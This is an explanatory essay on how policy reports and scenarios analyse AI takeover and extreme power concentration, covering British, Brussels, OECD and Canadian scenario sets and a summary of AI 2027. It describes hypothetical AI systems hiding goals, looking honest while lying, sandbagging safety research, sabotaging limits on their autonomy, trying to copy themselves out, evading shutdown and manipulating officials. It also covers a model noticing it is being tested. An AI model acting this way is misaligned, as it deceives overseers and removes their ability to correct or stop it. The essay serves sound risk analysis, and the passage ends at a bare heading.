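# How policy reports analyse the risk of AI takeover and extreme concentration of power

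## What are these reports trying to find out, and with what tools?

Governments, think tanks and research groups publish reports on two ways advanced artificial intelligence could change who holds power. AI systems might take control of society away from people, or a few people might use AI systems to take control away from everyone else. Neither has happened. The reports try to work out how either could happen, how likely it is, what early signs to look for and which precautions would help.

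The worry that machines could take control from humans predates AI. Samuel Butler considered it in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Governments took it up in November 2023, when world leaders at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, asked for a shared assessment of the science. The second edition of that assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), treats loss of control over AI as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity.

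### The outcomes

**AI takeover** means AI systems gaining decisive power over society against the will of the people meant to control them. For example, a company might use thousands of AI agents, programs that plan and act on their own, to do its research. The agents could pursue a goal nobody intended while behaving well in tests, copy themselves to computers elsewhere, and eventually run power grids and payment systems without people being able to regain control.

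Takeover is the extreme form of **loss of control**, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A swarm of agents would meet this definition, even without governing anyone, if it rented its own servers, earned the money to pay for them and could be stopped only by cloud companies shutting down much of their business.

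Official definitions of loss of control differ on how severe it must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 edition of the international report required that there be no clear path to regaining control. If a model could not be shut down for an afternoon but was then brought back under control, that might meet the European definition but would not meet the other. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on the distinction between cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible". That seems sensible, since an emergency plan can help in the first kind of case, while only prevention helps in the second.

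People could also lose control without any AI system seizing it, by handing over so many decisions to AI that nobody can do without it. Bengio and colleagues treat this passive loss of control separately and concentrate on AI systems that actively undermine control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that drew on more than 100 participants from 13 countries, covers both forms.

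**Power concentration** means a small group of people gaining power over the economy, the state or the military that the rest of society can no longer check. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for the extreme version: AI enables the group to acquire power, the group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A monopoly that a parliament could still break up would not meet the third condition. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives a fictional example in which a company called Apex AI wins three of nine seats on a government council that directs all American AI development, and also supplies the council's computer systems. By 2035 Apex and one other firm control what the council reads and draft most of what it votes on, so their executives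 don't need to seize the council outright, though they could.

An **AI-enabled coup** is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI instead of human supporters. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* ends with a story in which the head of a US government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. The army buys those systems, and when the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House. The reasoning is that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse, and machines that do all their work remove that possibility. A coup is one route to extreme concentration of power, but it may not produce it, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, no single government makes all the important decisions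 in the world today.

### How takeover and human power grabs are related

The two dangers have much in common. Skill in weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking would help a rogue AI system and a human plotter equally. Some safeguards work against both, such as audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring of what AI systems do, and security against insiders who tamper with training.

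In a takeover, AI systems disobey the people in charge of them and impose their own aims, whereas in a coup they obey people who use them to seize power. Better methods for making AI follow its operator's wishes therefore reduce the danger of takeover, but they may leave the danger of a coup unchanged or even increase it, because a plotter who distrusts the AI has a reason to hold back. There is a similar tension over how many organisations should build advanced AI. 80,000 Hours notes that having a single developer would remove the competitive pressure to skimp on safety, but would also concentrate all the capability in one place.

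An AI takeover can be hard to distinguish from a human seizure of power. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor asked how to classify a coup whose leader believes he is in charge, when the AI systems are certain to win eventually and keep him in place because it suits them. Any estimate of "takeover risk" depends on how such cases are classified.

Policy can depend on it too. Another participant there reasoned that if rule by a human usurper were a tenth as bad as AI takeover, and also prevented AI takeover, then a coup would be the better option whenever the chance of AI takeover exceeded 10%. The reply was that a plotter has to trust AI systems to carry out the seizure and cannot use other people to check them, because most people oppose the plot. This would give an AI system with its own goals an excellent opportunity to take over. The one-tenth figure is also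 disputable. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that a person who decides to take over is probably less moral than average, and that an AI system doing so would suggest that its training had failed, perhaps completely.

### Why ordinary risk statistics fail

Insurers price a risk by counting past cases. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) accept that this works well for harms with a clear cost in money, but warn that it can miss harms that arise from several risks interacting or from features of a whole system. A more basic problem is that takeover and power concentration have no past cases to count. A short record without an event also proves little, since five years without one are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk of up to 45%.

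That calculation assumes a constant risk, but AI keeps changing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Later models can complete far longer tasks, so data on last year's systems may have little bearing on the risk from next year's.

Unlike volcanoes, plotters and AI systems may react to being studied. A plotter who learns how auditors look for hidden loyalties can hide them better. According to the 2026 Singapore document, the testing organisation Apollo Research could not get reliable evidence about one Claude model's real behaviour because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Warnings can also affect the outcome. If governments act on a high estimate of the risk, the event may never happen, and nobody will know whether the estimate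 was right.

Finally, some of these outcomes would leave no one to record them. Beard, Rowe and Fox, in a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions cannot be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once".

Analysts use the term **deep uncertainty** when they cannot agree on the probabilities or on how the system they are studying works, and here they disagree on both. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. Laboratory work can narrow some of these differences. Researchers already measure whether AI systems can copy themselves or resist being shut down, but results on separate abilities are still far from showing that a system could combine them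 against determined opposition. The 2026 Singapore document calls the assessment of loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for better evidence. Other fields have faced the same problem. Song and colleagues note that engineers in nuclear safety and flight control routinely analyse accidents that have not yet occurred, and that similar techniques mattered in the debates over smoking and the ozone layer.

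### The families of method

Government planners often use **scenario sets**. They choose a few critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both very important and very uncertain, such as how capable AI becomes and how many organisations have access to it. They then combine the possible outcomes into several contrasting futures, usually without probabilities, and a ministry can check its plans against them.

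A **scenario forecast** is one detailed, dated story that its authors offer as their best guess. They start from trends in computing power and AI ability, then add their own judgement of how companies and governments would react. The Apex story, which runs from 2029 to 2035, is not a forecast because 80,000 Hours present it purely as an illustration.

Analysts who build a **threat model** ask who or what could cause the harm, by what means and under what conditions. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: AI systems that can undermine control, a tendency to use that capability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The finished model sets out the sequence of steps leading to the harm and the points where a safeguard might interrupt it.

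In a **tabletop exercise**, people play decision-makers in an invented crisis while the organisers feed them new developments. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk uses a role-play of AI futures called Intelligence Rising. These exercises typically produce a list of gaps, such as a decision that every player thought someone else had the authority to make.

**Expert elicitation** collects the judgements of knowledgeable people in a form that others can compare, often as probabilities with reasons. The simplest form is a survey. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. Some studies also recruit superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

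**Risk models** come from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. The modeller breaks the path from hazard to harm into steps and estimates the probability of each, as a number or a range, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Three steps at 40%, 20% and 10% give 0.8% for the whole chain. Doubling each figure gives 6.4%, eight times as much, so modest uncertainty about each step can produce large uncertainty about the result.

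Economists and game theorists write **race or growth models**, which use a few equations to represent rival developers or economies. For example, if a company with 1% of world output grows by 50% a year while everyone else grows by 3%, it passes half of world output after a little over twelve years. The equations don't show whether the company could keep growing that much faster for that long.

### Possible, plausible, probable

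Readers can easily take these results to show more than they do. An outcome is possible if nothing known rules it out, plausible if someone can describe a believable route to it from the present, and probable if it is more likely than not. For example, an army whose robots obey one general is possible. It becomes plausible once an analyst explains how a rushed purchase could give one man control of the chain of command. Calling it probable requires a different kind of evidence. Detail can mislead readers because each event added to a story makes it more vivid but less likely to happen exactly as described.

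A report's intended use matters as much. A forecast fails if events turn out otherwise, but a scenario written to test a plan can be useful without coming true if it exposes a weakness in the plan. Beard and Hobson prefer to explore many futures, and complain that people keep asking them which catastrophe to worry about most, as if survival depended on identifying the right one in advance. But Beard, Rowe and Fox, in the same volume, argue that nobody can set priorities or trade one risk off against another without numbers. Both points seem right, and they help explain why the field still uses so many methods.

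### Reading the numbers

A **probability** can describe how often something happens in repeated trials, or how strongly a person believes it will happen. Only the second sense applies to an unprecedented event. Beard, Rowe and Fox insist that anyone who offers such a figure give reasons, so that others can challenge it.

Suppose five experts put the chance of AI takeover by 2050 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The **median**, or middle answer, is 5%, while the average is 17.6%. If the most worried expert changes their estimate from 60% to 95%, the average rises to 24.6% but the median is still 5%. Reporting only the median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, but it also hides how far apart the experts are.

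A **conditional forecast** is a probability that assumes something else happens first. Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all work by 2035. She puts the chance of AI takeover by 2050 at 20% if that happens and 1% if it doesn't. Her overall probability of takeover is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 6.7%. Newspapers could accurately quote her as saying either 20% or about 7%, but a report that gives only the 20% figure leaves out the condition it depends on.

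### Who writes the reports, and for whom

Government foresight units, which study possible futures, write mainly for ministers and civil servants. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation with roots in military planning, advises governments. University groups such as the Cambridge centre write for other researchers and for officials. The Forecasting Research Institute collects and studies predictions. Bengio and colleagues drew on its work and that of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, for the forecasts and scenarios in the international report.

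The intended readers affect what each report includes. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the international report, which makes no policy recommendations. *AI-enabled coups* urges AI companies and governments to adopt safeguards, which it sets out over 15 pages. 80,000 Hours advises people on their careers, so it also considers how neglected a problem is, which is less useful to a minister deciding whether to act.

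Much of the work on power concentration comes from small non-profits. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, working to reduce AI-driven power concentration, and some of them contribute to more than one report. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, for instance, belongs to the writing group of the international report and gave Stead and Hobbs feedback on their definition. When two reports in this field agree, it is worth checking whether the same people worked on both.

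## How do governments and think tanks build sets of alternative futures?

A ministry deciding how to regulate AI, or whether to buy it for hospitals, must commit years ahead, before anyone knows how capable the technology will be or who will control it. Its planners can test the decision against a set of possible futures, but these are hard to choose because even a few uncertain factors can combine in dozens of ways. Planners who choose freely may also pick the futures that suit a policy they already favour.

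**General morphological analysis** makes the choice of scenarios more systematic. The analyst lists the factors that matter and the possible outcomes of each, then compares the outcomes two at a time and removes pairs that could not plausibly occur together. Each remaining combination of outcomes, one for each factor, is a candidate scenario. The method needs no probabilities or equations, so it suits problems that nobody knows how to quantify.

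### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

A well-documented example is *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) by the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers. The office developed the scenarios in 2023, in time for the summit at Bletchley Park, and consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government.

The team began with 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI can improve itself and how far countries rely on global supply chains. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

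For each of the five, the office set two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low outcome was systems that respond to requests under human oversight and don't improve themselves. The high outcome was an early form of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) that could act without human input and set its own goals. The office called this two-way split an "unrealistically binary simplification" that it needed to keep the numbers manageable.

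Two outcomes for each of five factors give 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help identify five that were diverse and interesting. The team wrote each of the five as a story, restoring some of the detail that the extremes had left out.

An analyst would rule out any future in which people make little use of AI and AI causes mass unemployment, because employers can't replace large numbers of workers with software they hardly use. In its 2023 scenarios, the Government Office for Science treated use and job losses as a single factor, but the next edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), separates them and so has six factors. Six two-way factors give 64 combinations, and ruling out this pair removes 16 of them, whatever they assume about safety or international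 relations. On the 2023 grid of 32 combinations, ruling out one pair removes up to eight, and ruling out four pairs can be enough to leave exactly 13.

The result therefore depends on a handful of judgements that reasonable people could dispute. Even in this case, the office accepts that uneven adoption could cause significant job losses. A few large employers might automate their call centres and accounts departments while most other firms hesitate.

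### The 2026 update

The office published its new set in June 2026 because AI and geopolitics had changed so much since 2023. The team kept the earlier factors with some adjustments, rewrote the evidence behind them, and defined three trajectories for AI capability. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in the slowest trajectory, matches most people at most cognitive tasks in the middle one, and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in the fastest.

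The five scenarios are spread across these trajectories. The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor, with both ends of the scale being plausible outcomes for 2030. A score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
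| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the forefront of AI and that access is cheap and open. A high score for security means that AI does what its operators intend and that criminals and hostile states do less damage with it.

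Four of the five scenarios are based on ones in the 2023 set. The office added the other one, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. In it, AI mostly helps workers instead of replacing them, and allied countries agree on safety standards. The office had left largely favourable futures out of the 2023 set because most of its experts thought favourable outcomes would require government action.

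### Where takeover and concentration appear

Both dangers appear in the Take-Off scenario. The leading American AI companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which controls access to the most advanced systems. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months after the US government, and the public waits several months more. The partnership directs the equivalent of millions of brilliant remote workers, which extend its lead further, and it makes the most important military purchasing decisions.

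In this scenario, the leading AI system has acquired goals in training that its operators don't know about. It covertly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the incidents look isolated, the fixes seem to work, and officials dismiss the warnings because of the race with China. People still sign off on major decisions, but they struggle to understand the recommendations and nearly always approve them. Looking ahead to 2040, the office says that such systems could disrupt infrastructure or win over powerful people to keep their position, and that the most extreme outcome could be an existential threat.

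Milder forms appear in two other scenarios. In Open Frontier, where capability scores only 1, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market. AI generally behaves as intended in this scenario, but people overrule it less and less often, which is the passive loss of control described in the previous section.

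Since 2023, the set has lost the combination a coup plotter would want, which is AI far better than human experts that reliably obeys the few people who control it. The earlier set included "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", with the top score for capability, tightly controlled access and a 4 for safety. When the office turned it into Take-Off, it merged in themes from another scenario and cut the safety score to 1. This gave the set a clearer account of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its operators did not intend, but an official who wanted to test safeguards against a coup would now have to write a new scenario.

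### No likelihoods and no British policy

The Government Office for Science does not assign probabilities to its five scenarios. It regards the future of AI as deeply uncertain, and believes more data or calculation cannot resolve this uncertainty. The scenarios also overlap, and the real future could mix several of them or move from one to another, so nobody could divide 100% probability among them.

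The office also leaves any new British government policy out of the scenarios, because officials need to test policies against them. If Transformation Economy already included a successful programme to retrain displaced workers, a minister couldn't use it to judge whether Britain needed one. Other governments do act in the scenarios. In Take-Off, for instance, China nationalises its AI industry. In 2023 the Government Office for Science acknowledged that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing". A grim scenario therefore shows the problem Britain would face without a response, not what the office expects to happen.

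### Testing a policy

In a **stress test**, officials check how a proposed policy would perform in each scenario. They note where it fails and look for changes that would help in several futures. Suppose a regulator plans to rely on AI companies to report malfunctions. That might work in Slow Burn, where the failures are visible, such as an agent deleting someone's emails. In Take-Off, the AI conceals its behaviour, so the companies would honestly report a series of unrelated faults, each apparently fixed. The regulator would need evidence that didn't come from the AI or its developer.

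The office recommends two other exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to find the steps that would lead to it. In the other, they add a shock, such as agreed safety checks failing because nobody can test a general-purpose system in all its possible uses.

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It treated high AI capability as a fixed assumption and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Its analysts extended these further into the future, compared their effects on patients, staff and fairness, and revised them after interviews with clinicians, regulators and AI experts. The published account explains this procedure carefully but names no policy that the department changed as a result. The office reports regular demand for its scenarios across government, which shows that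 officials find them useful, but it is harder to establish whether officials make better decisions after using them.

### Scenarios from other institutions

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used the same method with more factors and published some of its reasons for discarding combinations. Its team listed 25 factors and kept nine that seemed distinct and reasonably independent. They treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. This gave 512 combinations. The team removed those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised the storylines with 20 experts from outside the AI industry.

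One pair they struck out combined an arms race between the United States and China with no automated AI research. They reasoned that governments would probably not make AI such a high security priority without the rapid gains from automation. They also dropped futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. They explained that they left out this outcome because misuse is more relevant to policymakers and they wanted fewer scenarios, "not because it is unlikely".

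The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges five scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. Each scenario runs for several years and then splits into two endings.

| Scenario | Shared story | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits | A bright winter: useful, widely available tools | Decentralised mayhem: criminals exploit open models |
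| Big AI | A few American firms dominate | The agent economy: Europe builds a competitor | Silicon blackmail: firms use their dominance against governments |
| Diplomacy | Incidents push governments to cooperate | Licensed utopia: a treaty licenses a few developers | Unstable pause: distrust revives the competition |
| Arms race | The US and China start secret state projects | Hot war: fighting over Taiwan | Multipolar world: an uneasy truce |
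| Take-off | AI automates its own development | The cognitive revolution: abundance under AI management | Loss of control: AI turns on people |

The branching is most informative in Take-off. By 2030 AI systems run entire organisations, and the people nominally in charge approve what the systems recommend. In one ending this continues and people grow healthier and richer, though many feel they no longer control events. In the other, drones the size of birds begin assassinating political figures in early 2032. Because both endings share the same history up to 2030, a government that judged the systems by their behaviour in 2029 could not have told which ending it was heading for.

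In Silicon blackmail, power becomes concentrated without superhuman AI. The dominant firms' systems still can't come up with promising scientific ideas, but European businesses depend on them, and the firms suspend their services when Brussels tightens its enforcement. European governments still resist, so this falls short of the entrenched and irreversible arrangement in Stead and Hobbs's definition. In Licensed utopia, the world largely solves the problem of controlling AI, and a treaty that makes AI safer also concentrates it in the few companies licensed to build the most advanced systems.

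*AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), draws on a full-day exercise in the spring of 2025 for people from government, academia and business. CIGI held the exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Participants discussed the scenarios in small groups, and staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight organisation, led two of the groups. An exercise like this can reach officials who would never read a long report, and it lets them hear where colleagues' assumptions differ from their own.

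In the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) consider only how capable AI might become. In their four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. For the scenario in which progress stalls, they compare AI with passenger aircraft, which grew steadily faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

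Hobbs and colleagues give arguments for and against the plausibility of their four scenarios, and conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of them. They say little about who would hold power in each. They treat concentration mainly as something that might speed up or slow down progress, because a few companies hold most of the money, talent and computing power. Analysts of takeover or coups can use the paper as a starting point for what AI might be able to do, but they have to work out the rest of each scenario themselves.

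These projects are not fully independent. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also advised on the Brussels scenarios and the British update, and several CIGI staff were on the Brussels group's expert panel. The overlap may explain some of the resemblance between the sets, including the two scenarios called Take-off.

### Why use scenarios instead of a forecast?

Even the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict AI progress to 2030. A plan based on one forecast may fail if that forecast is wrong. Suppose one future has a 40% chance and three others have 20% each. A policy that works only in the most likely future has a 60% chance of failing, so a minister might prefer one that works adequately in all four.

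Scenario planners therefore look for measures that help in many futures. In 2023 the Government Office for Science named three that officials were unlikely to regret: reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use AI safely, and strengthening international collaboration. These are sensible, but so general that a government could have chosen them without scenarios. The method is more useful when a specific plan fails in a specific future, as the regulator's reporting scheme does in Take-Off.

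Scenarios also make some conversations easier. A civil servant can ask what a department would do about an AI system that conceals its goals without the government having to say it expects one. And because departments share a set of futures, the health and defence ministries can at least check whether their plans make the same assumptions about the future.

Planners can combine the two approaches. The Centre for Future Generations used projections from AI 2027, a detailed scenario forecast, as an upper limit for the computing power available in its own stories.

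Scenarios, like forecasts, can go out of date. In the OECD scenario where progress stalls, AI in 2030 can complete programming tasks that take a person about four hours, succeeding half the time. According to the Government Office for Science, the best systems had already reached about twelve hours on a similar measure by February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. The low end of the office's own 2023 capability scale, where AI only answers requests, was also out of date by 2026, when AI agents were carrying out long tasks by themselves. A set of scenarios can still be useful if it is wrong about which future arrives, but it is much less useful if the real future lies outside its range.

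### The choice of factors

Scenario builders can only combine the factors they have chosen. The British distribution factor describes how companies and countries share the development of AI, but not who commands the systems inside a government or a company. None of the five British scenarios follows a faction that uses AI to seize a state, and none of the ten Brussels endings centres on a coup. This absence isn't evidence that experts consider coups far-fetched, because the builders had no factor that would have produced one.

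Definitions can also rule out futures. The Centre for Future Generations defined a "clear front-runner" as one developer at least a year ahead of the rest. It ruled out combining this with an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there was an international agreement. The two conditions look contradictory if the front-runner is American. Taken literally, however, the rule also excludes futures in which China is clearly winning, because a Chinese developer a year ahead of everyone would meet both conditions.

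Although the two teams used the same method, they also evidently disagreed about which futures were plausible enough to put before ministers. Besides the arms race without automated research, the Brussels team set aside futures with neither automated research nor a reliable way to align AI, because they thought misalignment would matter less when AI was weaker. The other team's Open Frontier scenario comes close to both kinds of excluded future. In it, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, yet rogue systems evade shutdown and the great powers wage cyberwar. The comparison is inexact because the teams defined their terms differently.

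The teams that build these scenarios don't claim to have covered everything. The British office asks departments to write their own versions, and it made job displacement a separate factor after reviewers commented on the earlier set. The Brussels team first assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict, then added the uneasy truce when experts argued that countries might act with more restraint. Outside review works if the reviewers notice what is missing, so including people who study how governments fall would help identify missing coup scenarios.

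### Missing probabilities

A scenario without a probability is easy to misuse. One official may dismiss the Take-Off scenario as science fiction, while another may give it a one-in-five chance because it is one of five scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it. That is a reasonable way to start a discussion, but a treasury choosing between expensive precautions eventually has to consider how likely the danger is.

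Officials can partly avoid the need to estimate a scenario's probability by calculating a break-even point. If a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £100 billion of damage in one scenario, it is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 1% chance, ignoring any benefits in other scenarios. Officials then only have to decide whether the chance is above or below 1%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. This doesn't work as well for AI takeover, because people disagree about how to put a monetary value on losing control of society.

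Another approach is to add probabilities back in. *AI Alternative Futures*, a survey project, asked participants to rate the likelihood and impact of individual elements, such as a particular pace of progress, and fed the ratings into a morphological model. Likelihoods are hard to combine, however. If respondents give rapid progress a 50% chance and poor safety a 40% chance, the chance of both is 20% only if neither affects the other. Analysts who use morphological analysis generally believe that such factors do affect each other, which is why they check for incompatible pairs. They would need to ask how likely poor safety is *given* rapid progress, and the number of such questions grows quickly as they add factors.

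Scenario sets still imply some judgements of likelihood. The Government Office for Science says that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated" towards 2030, although the Open Frontier scenario depends on the opposite. Calling a trajectory "continued progress" also makes it sound like the default. Scenario builders would serve readers better by saying openly when they consider a future less likely and have included it because its consequences would be serious.

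### Slow and mixed futures

Scenario sets tend to leave out intermediate futures because extremes make clearer contrasts. Users can narrow the range further. The British health department, for example, dropped both slow-progress scenarios because it wanted to know how the health service would cope with advanced AI. But a hospital could also waste a lot of money by reorganising around AI that arrives late.

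The short time horizon makes gradual loss of control particularly hard to show. People might hand over decisions to AI for decades without any single year looking alarming, and a scenario that ends in 2030 would cover only the beginning. The British office adds an outlook to 2040 for each scenario. In the Transformation Economy outlook, it expects people to lose influence as they delegate more key decisions, even if the AI remains secure. That outlook is a few paragraphs long, while the account of 2030 takes up several pages.

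Hobbs and colleagues deal with mixed futures by adding two variants to each of their four scenarios. In one variant, "Digital Only AI", progress continues but physical abilities lag behind. This matters for takeover because an AI system that can write excellent software but can't run a factory still needs people to keep the electricity on. Each variant makes the set more realistic but also longer. The Brussels team stopped at about ten storylines to avoid overwhelming its readers, so even a careful scenario set leaves out many futures its builders would consider plausible.

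## What can one detailed story of the future show?

A scenario forecast, unlike a scenario set, follows a single future. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 and has two endings, one in which superhuman AI kills almost everyone and one in which a committee of ten to twenty people controls it. Rodriguez and Cox say in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that millions of people have read the story, including US Vice President Vance.

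### How the team wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. Working forwards makes it harder to choose an ending first and fit events to it. This ending was a catastrophe, and they later added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same events.

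About 25 tabletop exercises informed the story, and more than 100 people commented on drafts. AI Futures Project's *About Us* lists Yoshua Bengio, who led the international report, and Rose Hadshar of Forethought among the reviewers, so the scenario isn't independent of other work in this field. The team offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

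Separate forecasts support the story, covering when AI will automate coding, how fast it will improve after that, and what goals it might acquire. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, argues that these forecasts turn a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution. They support some parts of the story better than others. The coding forecast starts from measurements of real systems, but the team found no consensus in the literature on AI goals and chose one hypothesis so that the story could continue.

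### From faster coding to a crisis

The plot depends on a feedback loop in which OpenBrain trains AI to help with AI research, which speeds up the research and so produces better AI. The team measures this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that the company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in three weeks without AI. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

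In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, which makes the White House much less willing to accept delay. In March OpenBrain's newest AI switches from reasoning in readable English to reasoning in long lists of numbers. This makes it more capable, but researchers can no longer follow its thoughts. The team behind the story is unsure whether this switch will happen. If the AI systems that automate research still think in mostly honest English, the team expects people to notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be more optimistic.

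By September a system called Agent-4 does AI research better than any person. Its training rewarded finishing tasks, but could reward honesty only where graders could check the answers, so Agent-4 learned to look honest. It wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. It doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain is about to have it design its successor, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

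A test result suggests that Agent-4 has been doing some safety research badly on purpose, because copies of it do better at the work when random noise is added to them. The evidence is not conclusive. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about the result, and the government puts officials alongside company executives on an Oversight Committee. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

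### One vote, two endings

In the race ending of AI Futures Project's story, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to generals, cabinet officials and members of Congress. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the US in Beijing. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace treaty that replaces both AIs with a jointly designed one, but the arrangement is really a bargain between the AIs. In mid-2030 the new system kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way.

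People lose control long before that. The team puts their last plausible chance of keeping it in December 2027, when the economy is booming and Agent-5 has done nothing visibly wrong. Agent-5 gains power mostly because people give it power. This is a takeover, but for two years it would look to most observers like the passive loss of control described earlier.

If two committee members had voted the other way, the story would have followed AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain cuts the link between copies of Agent-4 and questions them separately. The copies contradict one another, which provides enough evidence to shut the system down. Researchers then train a less capable replacement that reasons in English, and use it to develop safer successors.

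OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, and the government's response concentrates power. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to shut down five rival American projects and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which now holds half of the world's supply for AI. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials. Some of its members fantasise about taking over the world.

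The committee requires all its members to approve any change to the AI's written instructions. It also lets every member read the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use superhuman advice to plot against the rest. Researchers who can find hidden goals by reading the AI's reasoning can also detect a hidden loyalty to one executive. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI, partly because some members might otherwise go to the press.

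The team leaves open whether the committee gives up its power to Congress or keeps it, in which case it would probably entrench itself for good. Rodriguez and Cox describe the ending as an irreversible concentration of power, though the scenario is less definite. Whatever the committee decides, the measures that prevent an AI takeover put a small group in a position to seize power, and democracy survives only if enough of the group's members choose not to.

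The two endings shouldn't be read as equally likely, even though a close vote decides between them. The team wrote the race ending by asking what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, it asked what would most likely keep people in control from the same starting point, and it considers that ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic.

### Where the date came from

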